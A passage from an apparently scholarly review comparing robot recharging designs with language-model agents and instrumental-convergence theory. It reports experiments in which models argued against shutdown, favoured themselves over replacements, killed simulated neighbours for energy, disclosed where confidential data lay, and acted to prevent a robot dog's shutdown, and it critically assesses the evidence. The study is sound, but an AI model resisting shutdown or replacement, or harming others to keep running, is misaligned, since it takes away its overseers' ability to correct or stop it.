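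Discounting can keep such a reserve small. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Yoshida and Man used, a shortage 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of one now. An agent trained with a longer horizon would have more reason to prepare.

Homeostatic agents can learn to prepare. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a warning signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The simulated agent learned to warm itself at the signal, which kept its temperature closer to its set point after the injection. When the signal came without the injection, its temperature rose too high. Real animals did the same. Such an agent will risk a deviation now to avoid a bigger one later. Gathering a reserve follows the same logic, although the agent in this experiment had nothing to gather.

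A set point for energy also doesn't limit an agent's other goals. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting a penalty for internal imbalance from the task reward may prevent success at the task from making up for a serious imbalance. But success can still make up for it if the penalty has a fixed weight and grows in proportion to the imbalance. With a weight of 0.1, an agent 60 points from its set point receives a penalty of 6 per step, and a job with a reward of 10 is still worth doing. Pihlakas proposes a penalty that grows exponentially with the imbalance, which would act more like the energy constraints described earlier. For open-ended goals such as collecting gold, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that each extra coin is worth less than the last.

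Pihlakas built a set of benchmarks to test such ideas on a five-by-five grid. Most of the agents trained for about a million steps, then faced new layouts for 400 steps at a time. The table compares random movement, the learning method that did best on food with a set point, the language model GPT-4o mini, and hand-written rules.

| Task | Random | DQN, a standard learning method | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
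|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each with a set point | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold without a limit | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

DQN did almost perfectly when more food was always better, but no better than chance when it had to eat the right amount. Its best score on food with a set point was about −73, even when the layout never changed. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible.

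These scores combine the penalties for too much food and too little, so they don't by themselves show that the agents overate. Random movement seldom finds food in this world, as its score in the first row shows, and in the second row the trained agents scored about the same as random movement. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. Some versions of another learning method, A2C, had the same pair of scores in the fixed layout. Agents that overate would be unlikely to all do so by the same amount, so these may not have eaten. If so, the benchmark shows that a set point is hard to learn from, which is a different problem from overeating.

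Another of Pihlakas's tasks does involve the future supply, because food grows back more slowly when little is left and not at all once it is gone. Random movement scored 9.04, the best trained agent 4.67, and the hand-written rules 0.64. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find the food, which gives the food time to spread. But this task rewards food without a set point, so we can't tell from it whether a set point would have made the agents more patient. Nobody seems to have run the direct test of giving a homeostatic agent an unreliable food supply and somewhere to store food, then measuring how much it stores.

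*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on the related task of keeping quantities near a target of 100 despite random changes. They mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two they often did well at first and then let one drift further and further from the target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to raise its consumption of the second quantity by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step, and the level was almost 11,000 above the target.

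The surplus had no later use and the instructions had ruled it out, so this wasn't hoarding in any useful sense. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or defaulting to maximising. The models also hadn't been trained on a homeostatic reward. They were only given the targets and the results of each step as text.

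## Language models in charge of a battery

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested language models on balancing quantities that existed only as text. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) gave language models a robot with a real battery and dock. The researchers work at Andon Labs, which had already let models run vending machines. This time they asked the models to fetch and carry things around an office, and in particular to pass the butter.

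The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine with a camera and a laser scanner on a base made by iRobot. Its own software handled mapping, obstacle avoidance and the docking manoeuvre, while the language model decided what to do next. At each step the model received information about the robot's situation, produced reasoning and picked one tool from a list. Some tools drove or turned the robot, showed a map, took a photo or exchanged messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Others docked or undocked the robot, or reported its battery level.

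A Roomba has a rule that sends it to its dock when its battery falls below a threshold. Sharrock and colleagues describe no such rule for their robot, so the model had to check the battery, recognise that it was low and call the docking tool. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task, didn't mention the battery. It told the model that it was an office manager called Andon-E, with a tray but no arms, and that when it had nothing left to do, it should put itself in the best position to help later. A model could infer from this that it ought to recharge, since a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone.

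People weren't guaranteed to be able to override the robot through the chat either, because a message telling it to stop would work only if the model read it and acted on it. With a drone, by contrast, the designers decide in advance at which stages a pilot can cancel a landing.

### Trips to the dock that had nothing to do with hunger

Each model attempted six tasks five times. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of its attempts, while three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95 per cent. Nobody seems to have published newer scores on these tasks, but models have become much better at controlling robots. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 37 per cent on Butter-Bench, couldn't connect to a robot dog without human help. Ten months later, Claude Opus 4.7 did a set of tasks with the dog by itself, about 20 times faster than the fastest human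 team (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026). In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and light industrial jobs with a simulated humanoid.

Some of the old failures still show how easily an observer could mistake something else for a self-maintenance drive. In one task, a user asked the robot to deliver butter and then go back to charge. The model was supposed to wait until the user had taken the butter, but models did this in only 10 per cent of runs. Grok 4 sent the robot to its dock six seconds after announcing the delivery. It was probably rushing through its instructions rather than putting the battery before the job, since the robot started every task with enough charge and the user had told it to go and charge. Claude Opus 4.1 abandoned a different task and went back to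 base because it had turned the robot so many times that it was lost.

The models were also poor at avoiding damage. During testing, one tried to drive the robot down a flight of stairs. After the researchers told it that it had wheels, it began to avoid stairs, but it often failed to recognise them in the camera image. It once drove closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, and went over the edge. In the 1960s, the Hopkins Beast avoided such falls with switches under its body. A model's training text includes plenty about the danger of falling downstairs but nothing about the particular robot the model will control.

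### The dock that failed at 19 per cent

The best-known episode happened while Andon Labs was still developing the set-up. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot when the dock malfunctioned and the battery was running down. The model repeatedly received the task of redocking.

Its first replies were sensible. It checked whether the robot was docked, tried to dock, got a timeout error and reported that the battery was at 19 per cent and not charging. It suggested that somebody make sure the dock was visible and, after a second failure, check the dock's power supply. Much later, in replies it numbered as loops, it produced pages of theatrical distress. Loop 21 was a mock system crash and loop 22 an existential crisis. Loop 23 described the robot having therapy for "docking anxiety", and by loop 25 it was presenting the failure as a musical.

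There are several reasons to doubt that this text shows panic about a dying battery. The battery reading was 19 per cent in both the first calm reply and the musical. Between the two, the number of failed attempts had grown, and so had the amount of strange text the model had produced. The model could count its loops, so at least some of its earlier replies were probably still part of its input, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives. Much of the material was also borrowed. The model quoted HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, adapted Hamlet's "To be or not to be", and set its complaint to a song from *Cats*. In the therapy scene, it prescribed an emergency restart, which does not fit well with a fear of being switched off.

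The model tried to dock because docking was its assigned task, not because of a drive of its own. The incident is better evidence that the system lacked a safeguard, such as the Beast's time limit on each behaviour. Like the STRANDS robots, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked for human help, which it did in its first two replies, but it kept receiving the same task.

Sharrock and colleagues were concerned at first, but could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4's only reaction was to use more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge.

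The incident prompted the researchers to test whether a low battery could push a model into misconduct. They led models to believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, and offered a repair in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 shared some, perhaps without recognising that it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the information but revealed where to find it. The researchers report no comparison with a full battery, so these tests don't show that the low charge made a difference.

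### Routine battery management

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes an outdoor robot, Valdemar, that a language model sent out from a shelter to scan several locations. In one test, the researchers made a simulated battery drain quickly so that its state changed to "low" during the trip. The model could respond only between actions, so if the battery became low just after the robot set off for a location, the robot might keep driving away from its shelter until it arrived. A simple threshold rule that ran all the time and could interrupt the model would avoid this delay.

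*AgentSpec* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 mini, controlling a simulated courier with an electric scooter, charged early. After the first delivery, the scooter had 12 per cent charge and a range of 310 metres, and several of the waiting orders required longer trips. A charging station was 46 metres away. The agent's software had stored a note about an earlier time when the battery ran down, and the agent charged before accepting more work.

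The agent charged in order to complete its deliveries, which resembles an instrumental drive. But the lesson was stored in a written memory that a person could read or delete, not in the model's weights. The memory may not have been necessary, since *AgentSpec* acknowledges that a cautious agent could have recognised the risk from the battery level and the list of orders alone.

### A simulation without a stated goal

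Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether language models would try to keep themselves running without being given a reason to. They put eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. An agent used 1 unit of energy per step when standing still, 2 when moving and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 by finding an energy source. Agents could also share energy or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal. By contrast, the prompt in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) states that each agent's primary goal is to survive, so survival behaviour in that simulation may simply be obedience.

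Agents that were alone looked for food without being told to. GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy within 200 steps. Every model gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt presented the grid as a list of coordinates as when it presented the grid as a map drawn in text characters.

Two harsher tests produced the results that attracted attention. In the first, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, and killing the other at once would give it about 20 more. In the second, a single agent had instructions to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Some runs had a safe route, but in others poison lay in the way, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on it would soon kill the agent.

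Masumori and Ikegami report percentages but not the number of runs. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six runs per condition, and the standard deviations are consistent with this. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy 0.333 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816. One run with two shares and five runs with none would give exactly these figures. The table converts the percentages to runs out of six.

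| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
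| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With so few runs, the exact rates mean little. A model that attacked 30 per cent of the time would still have about a 12 per cent chance of making no attacks in six runs. But GPT-4o attacked five times and five other models never did. That gap is too wide to dismiss as luck, so the models probably did differ.

The results don't support the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Masumori and Ikegami class among the larger models, never attacked in this test. These two and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time.

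### One instinct or several habits?

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. People often write about getting food, avoiding danger and competing for resources, and a model that learns to predict such text may also learn the reasoning in it. This is plausible, and one of the paper's examples supports it. An agent with plenty of energy wrote in its memory about maintaining "colony viability". The prompt didn't mention a colony, so the idea presumably came from training.

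*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests more directly whether text can have this effect. The researchers trained models further on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, for example because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. They tested the models in 36 new scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns. The models still treated their continued operation as worth preserving, most strongly when their training answers had given the model a personal stake in continuing. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for staying in operation but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

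Text alone can therefore produce a habit of arguing against shutdown, with no battery and no reward for staying on. But these researchers wrote their examples to produce that habit. Their result shows that the route Masumori and Ikegami propose is possible, not that GPT-4o's attacks arose that way.

The word "instinct" also suggests a single tendency that appears in different situations, which doesn't fit the results of the two tests well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of its runs of one test, but in the other it always obeyed the order to walk into poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when it was close to starving, yet usually refused to walk into the poison. Perhaps Gemini 2.5 Pro improvised only when it had no instruction to follow.

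Refusing the poison may not have been self-preservation. The models that always obeyed advanced about 7 squares on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have good reason to stop at the edge. GPT-4o mini's result is even weaker evidence of self-preservation, because it obeyed in only half of its runs when the route was safe.

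### What the prompt contributed

The prompt set no goal, but it was far from neutral. Each agent read that "you die" if its energy drops below zero, and that killing was a way to get energy. It also had to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step. A model could treat this as the opening of a survival story and continue it. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour with milder descriptions of the attack, but they don't report a version without the word "die".

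Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, and GPT-4o's attacks fell from five runs in six to one. They suggest that GPT-4o may have been showing a genuine survival instinct in the original test, since a model that was merely playing to win should have attacked in the game too. But a model playing a character would also change its behaviour if the story changed, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. The drop from 83 to 17 per cent is also less certain than it looks, because a gap at least this large between two sets of six runs would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. The same sentence eliminated attacks by Gemini 2.5 Flash but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

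The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the same problem with two other experiments on self-preservation. Both put models in artificial crises and gave them strong hints about what was at stake, so role-play and instruction-following could explain the results. Some prompts encourage dramatic answers. For example, the one in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) requires the model to choose between two strategies and then reveal the "true inner thoughts" behind its choice.

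*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that such behaviour follows from the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions, with no need for an instinct or a role. It also repeats a suggestion that reward training on mathematics and coding teaches models to get around obstacles. The explanation fits an agent with a task better than it fits Masumori and Ikegami's starving pair, who had none. GPT-4o may still have adopted survival as a goal, since that is the obvious aim in a world where agents eat, reproduce and die.

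*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the language of life and death. It asks a model whether to replace one AI system with another, using the same performance figures twice, once with the model as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. A model that recommends keeping the old system in the first case and replacing it in the second is judging by its role rather than the figures. Some models did this, and invented risks of switching that they dismissed when the roles were reversed. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 per cent better. This is a fairer test because the figures stay the same, but telling a model which system it is may also prompt it to argue for that system.

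### Later simulations and robots

No one seems to have repeated the two-agent test on current models. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related simulation with GPT-4o mini, the weaker model that never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's test. The agents attacked in about 1.2 per cent of 376,419 opportunities, even though they had been told in the prompt that genetic difference makes aggression more likely. When agents saw a neighbour, they mostly moved. Attacks were somewhat more common where food was scarce. But an attacker in this simulation could lose and die, so avoiding fights was also a good way to survive.

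In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents used energy for every piece of text they generated and stopped operating when their budget ran out. Larger models consistently used more energy than they gained, even after the researchers removed an extra penalty for size, so whatever they had absorbed from stories about survival didn't make them use energy sparingly. Smaller models were unexpectedly resilient.

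Scarcity doesn't always lead to violence either. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) had limited energy and lifespans, and they developed cooperative norms and a division of labour. The startup Emergence AI ran five simulated societies for up to 15 days each. According to Fortune (2026), the one run by Claude stayed stable and had no crime, while the one run by Grok had 183 crimes and died out within four days. With one society per model, the difference could partly be chance, but it fits the wide variation Masumori and Ikegami found.

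Results from text don't transfer reliably to robots. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave five recent Claude models the same everyday situations as written questions and as jobs for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. As robot controllers they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the results don't estimate how often the models would fail in everyday use. Still, a model might write calmly about a low battery and handle one badly, or write a musical about it and dock normally once the dock works.

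The experiments with batteries and food also don't test how a model responds to being shut down. In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. It did so less often when it was instructed to allow shutdown.

The Khepera began to visit its charger reliably only after thousands of lives in which a flat battery lowered its score. GPT-4o needed only a page of rules, and there is no sign that it had a battery to look after in training. Floreano and Mondada tested for a drive by changing the Khepera's battery level and keeping everything else the same. With a language model, researchers therefore also need to keep the energy level the same and change the words, as Masumori and Ikegami did with their sentence about a game. If wording matters as much as their results suggest,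 an engineer could change what a robot does just by rewording its warning from "battery at 5 per cent" to "you are about to die".

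## What the designs have in common and where they differ

Rewording a battery warning might change what a language model does, but it wouldn't affect a robot vacuum, which only compares its battery reading with a threshold. The table compares the eight kinds of machine described so far.

| Machines | What they sense | Where the drive sits | What ends it | What it outranks | Who can overrule it | How it failed |
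|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Walter's tortoises | Light; a weak battery only weakens the amplifier | Circuit | The charger, which holds the tortoise until the battery is full | The turn away from bright light, but not obstacle avoidance | Anyone, with the lever at the back | No record of a fully successful cycle |
| Hopkins Beast and later threshold robots | Battery charge and, in the Beast, current at the socket | Rule | An upper charge level | The task, but not safety cut-offs | Anyone who can reach the switch | Missed docks, blocked paths, software that never started the rule |
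| Drones | Voltage or remaining charge, sometimes also the flight time home | Rule | Landing | The flight plan, and sometimes the pilot | The pilot, except during forced landings on some models | Strong wind, doubtful battery readings, a climb into power lines |
| Brussels robots | Battery charge, charging current, two kinds of light | Rules whose effects add up | A falling charging current | Nothing outright | Not reported | Not reported |
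| Robots with energy constraints | Charge, and often the energy needed to reach the charger | Constraint | A nearly full battery | Any task command that would use up the margin | Anyone with a switch that bypasses the optimiser | Other robots blocking the way to the charger |
| Evolved Khepera | Battery level, lamp, floor colour, walls | Neural network selected by a fitness function | Instant recharge on the black floor | Exploring, when charge is low | The workstation, which ended each life after 150 steps | Obstacles; a lamp moved away from the charger |
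| Agents with homeostatic rewards | Distance from set points | Reward | Reaching the set point | Depends on the size of other rewards | Not tested | Some agents never learned to eat the right amount |
| Language models | Battery level, as text | Text: the prompt, stored notes and training data | The model's decision | Varies with the wording | Anyone whose message the model acts on | Repeated attempts at a broken dock; no response in the middle of an action |

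Where the drive sits in a design does not predict reliability well. Threshold rules kept office robots running for weeks, but one also sent a drone into power lines. The factors in the other columns explain more of the difference in reliability.

### Features that went with reliable recharging

The designs that recharged well share five features: a direct measure of charge, a reserve based on the energy needed to get home, a clear end point, priority for recharging over the task only when the battery needs it, and surroundings that help the robot recharge. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

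Mod I, the first of the two Hopkins robots, used electrical readings to start, confirm and end each charge, and Johns Hopkins APL recorded about 25 recharges in one run. Elsie did not measure its charge, and Holland found no record of it completing a fully successful recharging cycle. Electrical readings may therefore help a robot recharge reliably, but the comparison is limited because Elsie had a working charger only briefly.

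Seth's simulated Kheperas are a fairer comparison, because they all had the same kind of network and the same scoring formula. When Seth removed the walls, a robot from the group that responded more to battery level reached the charger more often than one from the group that mostly followed a fixed route. But the robots that responded more to the battery also responded more to the lamp, which may explain part of the difference.

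Fouad and colleagues provide the best test of an energy reserve based on the trip home. At the higher of the two speeds they tested, a robot with a cautious fixed threshold never exceeded its energy budget, but it explored less than one that calculated its reserve. A cautious threshold can therefore be safe, and calculating the reserve mainly lets the robot do more work. The calculation helps most when the energy needed to get home varies a lot, as it does for a drone flying in wind, and less when an indoor robot is never far from its dock.

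A robot may leave its charger too early if it has no clear point at which to stop charging. Some of Godzik and colleagues' robots left early when charging took longer, and Notomista and Egerstedt's robots left early when nothing kept them charging until their batteries were nearly full.

The charger, rather than the robot, can determine when charging ends, as Elsie's hutch was meant to. Floreano and Mondada simulated instant charging for the Khepera. They were also building a real charger that would grip the robot and disconnect its neural network during charging, so the network would not have needed to learn to wait.

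A robot also needs a way to end failed attempts. The Beast had a timer that stopped any behaviour that went on too long, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the task of docking at a charger that didn't work.

Recharging has to take priority over the task at some point, but Spier and McFarland's simulations suggest that a robot shouldn't always put its most urgent need first. The robots with energy constraints gave recharging more priority as their energy margin shrank. No one seems to have run the same robot with different priorities to measure how much this gradual shift helps.

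The designs usually ranked recharging below safety, which sometimes caused problems. Collision avoidance kept one firefighting drone away from its charger, and its battery fell below the minimum charge. Putting safety first was probably still right, since a collision could have brought down more than one drone.

The evidence for helpful surroundings is the strongest, because researchers changed the surroundings without changing the robot. When Floreano moved the lamp away from the Khepera's charger, the robot ran out of power under the lamp. Floreano and Mondada had made the original arena helpful on purpose, to see whether complex behaviour would emerge if they specified less in the score and gave the robot more features of its environment to exploit.

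Mod I also relied on helpful surroundings, even though APL built it for an "unmodified environment". The corridors were already quite regular, and the engineers adapted the robot to them. Wall sockets have a standard shape, and Mod I's loop included four at the one height the robot could use. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hopkins Beast* adds that the later robot looked for black outlets in white hallways, which would have made them easier for a photocell to detect.

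A robot's surroundings can also include other machines. An extended version of the Brussels arena included the "head", a camera on a swivelling mount. The head couldn't travel to the charging station, so it had to cooperate, according to Constructor University.

### Gaps in the record

Almost all the direct comparisons took place in simulation, and each covered only a few related designs. Nobody seems to have tested a threshold rule, a homeostatic reward and a language model on the same robot in the same building. The researchers also measured different things, so a 28-day run without expert help, a 96 per cent docking rate and 87 seconds without breaching the energy limit can't be ranked on one scale.

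Uneven reporting also distorts the table. Accident reports leave out the drones that returned safely, while robotics papers usually describe a system that worked and often don't mention how many attempts came before it. Drones therefore probably look worse in the table than they are. The cells for the Brussels robots are empty because Steels published no failure counts, so those robots may have failed too.

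Success stories also spread easily. Holland quotes an early newspaper report in which the tortoises climbed stairs and recharged their batteries from the light in the room, and calls reports like this inaccurate and sensational.

The case for the five features therefore depends partly on reasoning about how they work. The Khepera provides some independent evidence, because its controller evolved several of the same features, although the designers had supplied the battery sensor.

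### Dependable machines with narrow drives

A self-maintenance drive is broad if it responds to many kinds of threat in many ways. The robot vacuum's drive is narrow because it responds only to low charge and only by going to the dock. Language models are at the other extreme, having asked people to fix a dock, looked for food on a grid and argued against being shut down.

So far, the machines with the narrowest drives have recharged most reliably and language models least reliably. The published tests used models that are now old, though, and newer ones are much better at controlling robots, so the gap may well close. Even so, how reliably a machine recharges is separate from how broad its drive is. For example, a more accurate battery gauge would make a robot vacuum more reliable without making it tend to protect its off switch.

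Mod I shows how little a dependable drive requires. Its 17 on-off inputs allowed only 131,072 combinations. APL called recharging and coping with obstacles "survival mechanisms", and wrote that the robot had "survived entirely on its own". But the inputs represented things like a wall or a cover plate, and none of them represented survival.

The more sophisticated hand-built machines didn't need a model of their own death either. A drone that calculates when to turn back predicts how much charge it will have left, much as a car's display estimates the remaining range. A robot with an energy constraint keeps its energy margin from falling below zero, but its controller doesn't represent what would happen to the robot if it did. Engineers can therefore make a robot keep itself charged reliably without giving it any concept of its own existence.

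### Do robots need anything?

Carnegie Mellon University compares the tortoises' simple reactions to the "intelligence" of bacteria. *Adaptivity* (Barandiaran and Moreno, 2008) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It alternates between swimming forward and tumbling in random directions, and changes how often it tumbles depending on whether the concentration of food is rising. Overall, this moves it towards more food, as the tortoise's clumsy corrections moved it towards a lamp.

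A bacterium uses its food to keep rebuilding its own body, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. If this activity stops, the bacterium disintegrates, which is why Di Paolo and Iizuka call a living thing's processes *precarious*. A robot tortoise with a flat battery, by contrast, stays in one piece. This difference is decisive for philosophers in the enactive tradition, who trace mind to the activity by which living things keep themselves going.

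On this view, a thing has needs only if its existence depends on what it does. Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a thermostat that keeps a room at 23 °C. Someone else chose the temperature, and the thermostat would exist just as well in a cold room. An organism, by contrast, has to stay within certain limits to exist, so some states are good or bad for the organism itself. A robot has no such need for energy. Its "energy" is just a variable that people have given that name, and its battery level is "low" only in relation to what its designer or owner wants from it.

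The Khepera's simulated battery fits this description almost literally. The same behaviour could have evolved if Floreano and Mondada had called the battery "time remaining". Even EcoBot-II, which got its power from living bacteria digesting dead flies, did not build or repair its own wheels.

Among enactive philosophers, Barandiaran and Moreno accept robots as models for studying behaviour, but think that their lack of a self-producing body severely limits how far we can call them agents. Di Paolo and Iizuka don't rule out artificial autonomy in the strong sense, and doubt that it would require an artificial metabolism. They think a designer would have to create the conditions in which a system could form and sustain its own identity, instead of specifying the finished system. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, explored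 this approach with a simulation, but concluded that it did not meet all the criteria.

Froese and Di Paolo also draw a distinction that helps answer the objection. A system has *behavioural autonomy* if its behaviour is independent of the experimenter in some relevant sense, and *constitutive autonomy* if it produces and sustains its own identity under precarious conditions. The robots described here lack constitutive autonomy, but many have behavioural autonomy, which is enough to make them useful or dangerous.

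A drone in Georgia held its position as a pilot tried to drag it away, and its propeller injured the pilot's hand. The injury would have been no worse if the drone had needed to stay where it was. To prevent another injury, an engineer would have to know what the drone sensed, what it was regulating and which command would have stopped it.

Barandiaran and Moreno themselves separate regulation from what is good for the system. An organism might hold its temperature steady at 42 °C even though this harms it, and so regulate badly. An observer can therefore establish that a system regulates something, and how strongly, before deciding whether the result is good for it. The observer can also establish both facts about a robot for which nothing is good or bad.

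A defender of the objection could reply that having no needs does affect behaviour. Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that an externally designed system, however adaptable, will eventually reach a limit on how far it can change. If so, a robot, unlike an animal, might never find new ways to keep itself going. The Khepera that ran out of power under the wrong lamp fits this prediction.

However, the behaviour that worries people may arise well within the limit. A system doesn't have to be able to change without limit to interfere with an off switch. In Palisade Research's experiment, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, although neither the model nor the dog's body depended on its own activity in the enactive sense.

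The enactive argument matters more for how people should treat such a machine. If a robot has no needs, switching it off does it no harm, even when its battery is low and it is heading to the charger. Its designers would then have no reason to protect recharging from human override for the robot's sake. They would still have to consider the people and property around it, as they do when a drone makes a forced landing.

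## When learned agents come to preserve themselves

A robot with no needs of its own can still learn to keep itself running, as the Khepera did. Some theorists expect the same of almost any capable agent, whatever its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it can no longer play chess. The robot will therefore rate any action that lets this happen as very bad, and will try to stop anyone from turning it off.

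The argument requires only that the system has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that certain means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with a wide range of final goals. Omohundro, in the 2007 paper on which the talk was based, calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

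### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. It models the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

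In a simplified version of their example, a robot stands in a hallway with its off switch on one side and a door on the other. If it switches itself off, it stays off for ever. Behind the door are two spots, A and B, and the robot can stay at either indefinitely. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only its final state matters. Suppose being off, staying at A and staying at B are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step, in some order.

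| Reward for being off | Reward at A | Reward at B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go to A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go to B |

Switching off is best in only two of the six cases, because it allows one outcome and rules out the other two. With nine spots behind the door, switching off would be best in one case out of ten.

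Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. If the agent can reach at least two states besides the off state where it could stay for ever, more of these shuffles favour ending up in another state than favour shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, a player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

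They also define *power* roughly as the reward an agent can expect to obtain from a state, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

The theorem assumes an optimal policy in a finite, fully observed world. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent doesn't discount later rewards. If only the next step's reward counted, the hallway robot would compare the off state with the doorway, and each would have the higher reward equally often across the shuffles. The analysis also counts every shuffle equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward.

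### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, and they may not have learned to pursue reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has also raised the second objection, and it leaves open whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as having negative value.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It requires only that the decision-making process be *retargetable*, meaning that a change of goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. If designers can aim the hallway robot at the off state, at A or at B, two of the three targets keep it on, even if it gets there clumsily.

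In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered how training affects an agent's goals. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that, during training, was always at the end of the level. The rewards fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

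Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns one goal at random from all those that fit its training. They then consider a new situation where one action shuts the agent down. If the agent can reach *n* other states that it could keep revisiting, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. With nine such states, that is 90 per cent. The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, that future rewards are discounted only a little, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it met in training.

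Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that the agent learns a goal at random. For example, someone who comes across an unattended albino snake has probably never faced that situation, but their experience with other people's property makes them unlikely to steal it. Listing more ways to misuse the snake doesn't make good behaviour any less likely. Modern networks also apply much of what they learn to new situations, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests would often do so in unfamiliar settings.

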